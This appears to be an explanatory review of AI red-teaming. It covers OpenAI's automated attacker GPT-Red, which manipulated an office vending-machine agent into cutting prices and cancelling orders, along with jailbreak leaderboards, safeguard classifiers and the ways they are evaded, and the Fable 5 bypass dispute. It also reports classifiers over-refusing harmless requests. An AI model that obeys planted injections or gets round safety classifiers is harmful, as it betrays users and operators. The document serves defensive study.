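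In another trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An attacker with a good enough copy of a system can therefore do most of its learning before it queries the real one, so query limits can't slow that learning down.

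### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 therefore trained on strong and varied attacks, but GPT-Red's weights did not change in response to it. Wallace and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and a whole domain (agentic coding) left out of training | Resisted 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
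| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios, also left out of training | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The last row shows the largest change, but not all of it can be attributed to GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had been trained to prioritize some instructions over others, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 came several releases later and differed in many other ways. Several models in between had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The controlled experiment with three kinds of attacker is better evidence that a learning attacker causes some of the improvement.

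The figure of under 4% also needs careful interpretation. In August 2026 OpenAI added more detailed results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the numbers. Indirect injections, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against the flagship version, Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, respectively. Direct injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol.

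OpenAI calculates these rates by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender, so a rate can be low even when many scenarios were broken. The 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios it broke, so we can't compare it directly with the 3.77% for GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red, the attacker in this exercise, had also produced the attacks GPT-5.6 trained on. It could adjust its attacks during the exercise, so this was a much better test than replaying old prompts. But Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, a test also missing from the smaller self-play studies. The range of 50% to 89% may be a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. It implies that 11% to 50% of these hard cases still got through, although grading errors kept any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

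OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not decline. It also ran tests designed to provoke over-refusal and concluded that the model resists malicious instructions without refusing legitimate requests by default.

### Training on the weaker half of the attacks

To choose strong attacks for their first test, Wallace and colleagues ran each of a set of attacks several times against a defender and ranked them by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and used the stronger half as the test.

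With a random split, the training and test attacks would be equally hard, and a model could do well by learning to resist the tricks that both halves share. Splitting by strength is a harder test because the model must resist attacks that beat earlier defences more often than the attacks it was trained on did. Developers face the same situation after release, when someone may find an attack stronger than any in the training data.

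However, both halves came from the same attacker, so the test can't expose a weakness that GPT-Red never exploits. Luck also partly determines the ranking. An attack that works half the time has a one in sixteen chance of succeeding in all four trials, and the same chance of failing in all four. Some attacks in the top half are therefore no stronger than those in the bottom half, which makes the test somewhat easier than it sounds. An attack that was strong against the defender used for the ranking may also be weaker against GPT-5.6 for reasons unrelated to the training.

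Keeping the strongest attacks for testing also means not training on them. A developer who wants the most robust model would eventually train on them all, and would then need new attacks to measure the model's robustness.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to score

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. Instructions from OpenAI and the developer take priority over the user's, and text returned by a tool has the least authority. A program can detect many violations of this order without judging whether the content is dangerous. For example, if the developer forbids the model from revealing a certain PIN, the program can search the reply for it. If planted text contains an instruction to upload a file, the program can check whether the agent uploaded it.

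There is no such test for harmful help, so a judge has to decide whether the reply is dangerous, whether it is detailed enough to be useful, and whether it tells the attacker anything new. Automated judges often get this wrong, as the audit by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues showed, and a learned attacker will exploit their mistakes.

Grading by program can also produce errors. Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit ambiguities in a rule or in the program that checked it, so the defender lost points for reasonable replies. OpenAI later revised the grading to remove such cases. Clarifying a rule about a PIN is much simpler than fully defining dangerous help.

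It is harder to tell how close a failed attempt came in prompt injection than in jailbreaking. Shi and colleagues point out that a harmful reply can take many forms and that a judge can give partial marks, whereas an injection needs one specific function call. A model they asked to grade failed injections had trouble ranking them, so they instead measured how many edits would turn the target model's output into the desired call. GPT-Red's access to token probabilities helps with the same problem. Training on injections therefore gives an attacker more reliable rewards than training on jailbreaks, where a judge scores the replies, but less information from failures.

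GPT-Red did train on some jailbreaks. The attacker tried to steer a conversation towards help that OpenAI's policy forbids, in one message or over several. A detailed scoring guide, or rubric, measured how close the reply came to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tried to raise this score, and the defender tried to lower it by refusing or by giving a safe answer. Two filters removed attacks that would have scored well for the wrong reasons:

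- The first rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a change of form, such as a translation. The reply would look harmful but would tell the user nothing new.
- The second rejected prompts that did not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

The second filter keeps the training realistic but also narrows the range of attacks it covers. Someone trying to jailbreak a model has no reason to sound like an ordinary user, and odd-looking strings have worked as jailbreaks before. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on content-policy jailbreaks and on attacks that span several messages or use images.

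### Whether injection training protects against jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 provides a rough test of whether gains against prompt injection transfer to jailbreaks. On attacks through search results and function calls, its score for resisting injections was 0.910, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.423 for GPT-5.1. Its resistance to multi-message jailbreaks did not rise similarly, and OpenAI describes it as comparable to recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. An update the following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports the same for newer versions of Sol and Luna.

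Training against injections probably has limited transfer to jailbreaks because the two attacks require different checks. To resist an injection, a model has to detect that an instruction comes from a source with no authority to give it. A jailbreak instruction comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow within limits, so the model has to evaluate the request itself. Shi and colleagues also expect little transfer in the other direction, since even a perfectly safe model could follow a planted instruction.

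The jailbreak results are too noisy to rule out a small benefit. OpenAI gave the attacker several attempts and counted the defender as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any of them, so the judge's false alarms add up as the number of attempts grows. OpenAI notes that both the model and the judge must be reliable at high attack budgets, and it describes the results as directional. The models that GPT-5.6 is compared with were also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of injection training.

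OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports gains over the previous generation on both fixed and adaptive jailbreak tests. Models such as GPT-Red wrote the fixed prompts to break earlier GPT models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts were also chosen because they worked on older models, that selection partly explains Sol's lower score.

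The adaptive test is more convincing because its attackers adjusted their strategy over several messages and, OpenAI says, were quite different from the attackers used in training. Astra did better than earlier models, which suggests that some of its resistance extends to unfamiliar attackers. However, an attacker that adjusts within a conversation is easier to defend against than one that has trained against the model.

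OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's robustness, and the description of its fixed jailbreak tests mentions attackers that generated training data. The model evidently trained on jailbreaks as well, so these gains don't show that injection training had begun to transfer. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer legitimate ones. The model can apply a stricter standard to users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. This avoids imposing the same refusals on everyone, but it doesn't help against attackers OpenAI hasn't yet identified.

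### Prompt injection results after GPT-5.6

OpenAI continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach for Astra. The table shows how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. The figures for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

| Model | Indirect injections | Direct injections |
|---|---|---|
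| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 0.21% |

Astra's failure rate on indirect injections was about one eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The improvement was smaller on attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a firm that runs public attack competitions, tested both models on 1,810 selected injections. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, an improvement of roughly 3.5 times. The two tests used different scenarios and attacks, but we would expect a gap this large between the two improvements if part of Astra's gain were specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

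The other GPT-6 models improved less. GPT-6 Sol was only slightly more robust to indirect injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna was less robust than GPT-5.6 Luna, with a rate of 4.20% compared with 2.94%. Changes to the test or its settings may partly explain these results. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted multi-message jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-6 models on these injection tests, is the one OpenAI provides to free ChatGPT users.

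## Tests of deployed models and the safeguards around them

A company that sells access to a model usually adds safeguard classifiers and other checks around it. An outside tester therefore attacks the model's training and these checks together, as a real attacker would. In July 2026, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI compared models from four companies this way.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four products

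*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unlock most of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

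The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations were possible. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. Each attack went through up to three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

1. It ran on 8 harmful requests and had to succeed on at least 4.
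2. It ran on 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. It ran on all 72 requests for the domain, and counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
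| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did well and badly in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more reliably.

Newer models were not always more robust. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other domains they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5. They found none in any domain on the previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their test recorded only whether harmful help reached the user, so it can't separate the effect of a model's training from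 that of its filters. For example, GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but its filters may account for most of its robustness in this test.

The counts are probably too low, because the automated judge missed many successful attacks. When people labelled 600 replies, the judge turned out to have wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses fell evenly across requests, an attack that worked 90% of the time would score about 69%, short of the 75% threshold. For biological weapons, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The misses can't be quite that even in practice, since ten attacks passed the threshold on Grok 4.3. The missed successes may still help explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models.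 According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, which doesn't fit the full report's results for biology.

### What the cost figures mean

The averages of $58 and $278 are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and several of those found may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success:

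cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

They calculate that confirming a technique is reliable enough to count as universal takes 103 queries. If the attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops the weak ones, the average falls to 8 + 95s queries per candidate, where s is the share of candidates that survive. If s is 10%, the average is 17.5 queries. The method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. These figures measure something different from the averages in the table, so we can't compare the two directly.

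For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the cost is a statistical lower bound. If a share p of all random combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is about 5% when p is 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out that as many as 3 combinations in 1,000 would work, which would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The $14,200 figure is roughly the cost of finding one of them by random search with FAR.AI's tools. A better search method could cost less.

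### Attackers that the comparison left out

Timm and colleagues excluded every method that changes an attack in response to the target's replies, because such methods were too expensive to run at this scale. They acknowledge that these methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

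The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show that either would resist a learned attacker. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack but not their search attack. The leaderboard is more reliable for identifying weak products than strong ones, since an attacker has no need to train a model if random combinations of mostly public techniques break a product for $58. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers also got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

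Skilled people can adapt to a target too. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every system it tested. For some models, the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort, which differs between companies whose models are equally capable. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted. Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer link between capability and resistance, but they used automated attackers.

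More recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The table gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, for models tested in November 2026. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

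An attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 independent attempts at a success rate of 2.9% per attempt, or after 11 at 6.2%. These successes need not be universal jailbreaks, so the rates don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of zero universal jailbreaks for an earlier GPT model.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymised models. They succeeded 2.8% of the time, with rates ranging from 0.3% on the most robust model to 11.4% on the least robust. Only 1,179 contestants had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The overall rate therefore understates what a skilled attacker can do, and a learned attacker resembles the skilled minority more than the typical contestant.

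FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tries to account for it by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers. The refusal share carries more weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. The index tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques, with more sophisticated ones planned for later versions.

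### One message or several

Many tests give the attacker a single message, though real users can keep talking. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks that could adapt over several messages. They did the work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The table gives attack success rates for three of the models.

| Model | One message | Several messages |
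|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equal on single-message attacks, but multi-message attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude. Some models resisted multi-message attacks better than single-message ones. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was 35 percentage points lower over several messages than over one. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters of finished products, so their results reflect the models' training more directly than FAR.AI's do.

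Part of the difference may come from the number of tries, since each new message is another chance to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-message method may look better than another simply because it has a larger search budget. In *MultiBreak* (2026), conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and longer conversations did better still. However, all the single prompts came from one attack method, so a stronger method might have narrowed the gap.

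A fair comparison would give both kinds of attack the same number of queries. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the whole conversation, because each message can look harmless by itself.

### What classifiers add to a trained model

A safeguard classifier has to detect dangerous content but doesn't have to be helpful, and its developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. They argue that these jailbreaks pose the greatest risk because a non-expert making a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many different questions.

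The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Training has three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes harmless and harmful requests and replies that cover the list.
2. Automated tools translate and reword these examples and add known types of jailbreak. A language model also writes new attacks.
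3. One classifier learns to judge prompts, and another learns to judge replies while the main model is still writing them.

The output classifier estimates, after each token, the probability pₜ that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training loss is

L = λ × L(next token) + Σ over t of BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, and λ sets that term's weight. The sum includes every position, so it directly trains the classifier to recognise harm late in a reply as well as at the start. By contrast, the safety training that Qi and colleagues measured had mostly changed the first few tokens. The system stops the reply when pₜ passes a threshold.

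A disguised reply could still get past the output classifier, so Anthropic also trains the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication or make the reply unreadable without the prompt. This addresses a weakness of the methods that check a model's internal states during the reply, whose signals were weakest when the answer was disguised.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different attacks. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same 10%, the second classifier adds nothing. A learned attacker searches for attacks that both miss, so multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many of its attacks will succeed.

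### How well the classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system. For the first, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply. The first version refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

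The second version blocked chemical-weapons information and was much less strict. In automated tests with jailbreaks left out of its training, attack success fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The version with this low rate of false alarms had faced only automated tests, so the long human test supports the robustness of the strict version alone.

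Later tests of both kinds have had less favourable results. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest on a version of the classifiers in which four people got answers to all eight target questions within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The paper's own automated black-box method later produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed.

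The classifiers still made attacks much harder. Davies and colleagues note that human attackers have routinely got past models' safety training but struggle against dedicated classifiers. Anthropic has developed a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Timm and colleagues cite when they recommend monitors that read a model's internal states. They say such monitors are often harder to evade than filters that check only text. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' probes support this recommendation, since they caught harmful replies that the model itself continued.

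### Making it expensive to learn

If any classifier will eventually fail against an attacker with enough tries, the operator can try to make each try less useful or more difficult. Hiding token probabilities and classifier scores gives the attacker less information per try. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers without token probabilities needed about ten times as many queries.

It is very hard to hide whether a request got through, because honest users need to know when a system has blocked them. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, for example, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The automated method of Davies and colleagues used only this yes-or-no signal, so hiding everything else would not have stopped it.

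The attack by Davies and colleagues set off a very large number of flags, which an operator can count. They therefore recommend monitoring across many queries as well as judging each interaction by itself. The attack showed a weakness in the classifiers, but the accounts used were exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues expect that an ordinary account would have lost access, so an attacker without the exemption would have needed a way around the bans.

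Bans force an attacker who needs many queries to use many accounts. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 queries, half of them raise flags, and the operator closes an account after ten flags. The attacker would then need 5,000 accounts. If the operator could also link accounts by payment details or similar query patterns, it might stop the attack much earlier.

The threshold can't be too low, because honest users also trigger flags. If 0.38% of an honest user's requests raised a false flag, 1,000 requests would produce about four false flags. With a limit of ten flags per 1,000 requests, about 0.6% of such users would lose their accounts by chance. But false flags are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A security researcher or a chemist might reach the limit every week, so an operator would need a way to review bans or verify users with a legitimate need.

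Monitoring also requires keeping records. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the policy has real drawbacks with customers but allows the company to study jailbreaks and respond to them. None of these measures affects an attacker who practises on a copy, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the office vending machine. An outsider could train against an open-weight model with a home-made filter, but this helps only as far as the attacks transfer to the real system.

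### The Fable 5 case

Retraining classifiers quickly is another way to make attackers do more work, because an attack learned against one classifier may fail against the next. The best-documented recent example began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

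Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

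The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a variation designed to evade it. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after its return and found no universal jailbreak, but its attacks didn't adapt either. Anthropic says researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

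More than two weeks passed between the order and the model's return. If an attacker needs S hours to find a new bypass and the developer needs R hours to detect and fix each one, and the attacker starts again after every fix, the system is open for this share of the time:

R ÷ (S + R)

If attackers need 7 hours to find a new bypass, as the UK institute's testers did for some models, and the developer needs two weeks to fix it, a working bypass exists 98% of the time. The two figures come from different systems, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that fast retraining offers little protection unless finding a new bypass takes much longer than fixing it. Banning an account can take effect sooner than a new classifier, and gives the developer time to train one.

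### Disagreement over how serious it was

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed none of the advanced capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. On 12 June, the company had objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

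The government evidently considered the finding serious enough to restrict both models. It has explained its reasons much less publicly than Anthropic has, so most of the detail comes from the company whose product was at fault. Anthropic's first statement described a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and its later post added the exploit code. Anthropic calls the work routine defensive cybersecurity, but a further post about its classifiers lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. Both descriptions can be right if the exploit was trivial, but outsiders can't check this without the original report.

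Anthropic acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad even before the new classifier. It had deliberately included a "safety margin", so the classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic argues that the margin makes most jailbreaks less dangerous, because a minor bypass usually unlocks only requests inside it. However, honest users have more harmless requests blocked as a result, and the repair in June made this more common.

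Some outside researchers think that developers have too much control over such decisions. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and others, reports that companies listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers may hesitate to report a jailbreak because looking for one can violate the company's terms of use. Gleave's organisation tests models for many developers before release, which gives Gleave better access than most. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting possible Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks when it restored the model.

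The case involved human researchers, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that they used a learned attacker. It is therefore evidence of how a developer and a government respond to a jailbreak, but not of how well Fable 5 would withstand an attacker trained automatically against it.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft gives each cyber jailbreak a score on four criteria:

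| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on one narrow task | Works on many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

As Anthropic explains, the sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would have received level 0.

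The capability score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Rating a jailbreak as less severe when available tools offer the same abilities makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it could weaken standards across the industry. FAR.AI found that universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cost $58 on average. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an available tool, its weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks on better-protected models with similar abilities. A developer could then justify leaving a vulnerability unfixed because a competitor had not fixed its own.

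Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers the proposal in light of two decades of scoring software vulnerabilities. CVSS, the standard scale, rates how severe a flaw is, and a separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. The jailbreak draft adds severity and likelihood of exploitation into one number, so a dangerous technique that is hard to find can score the same as a milder one that everybody knows. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

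Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries gets a low score for ease of weaponization. But a learned attacker supplies both automatically, so the same weakness could take almost no human effort to exploit. Reviewers would need to score the weakness by what the best available attacking tool can do with it, and raise the score when a better tool appears.
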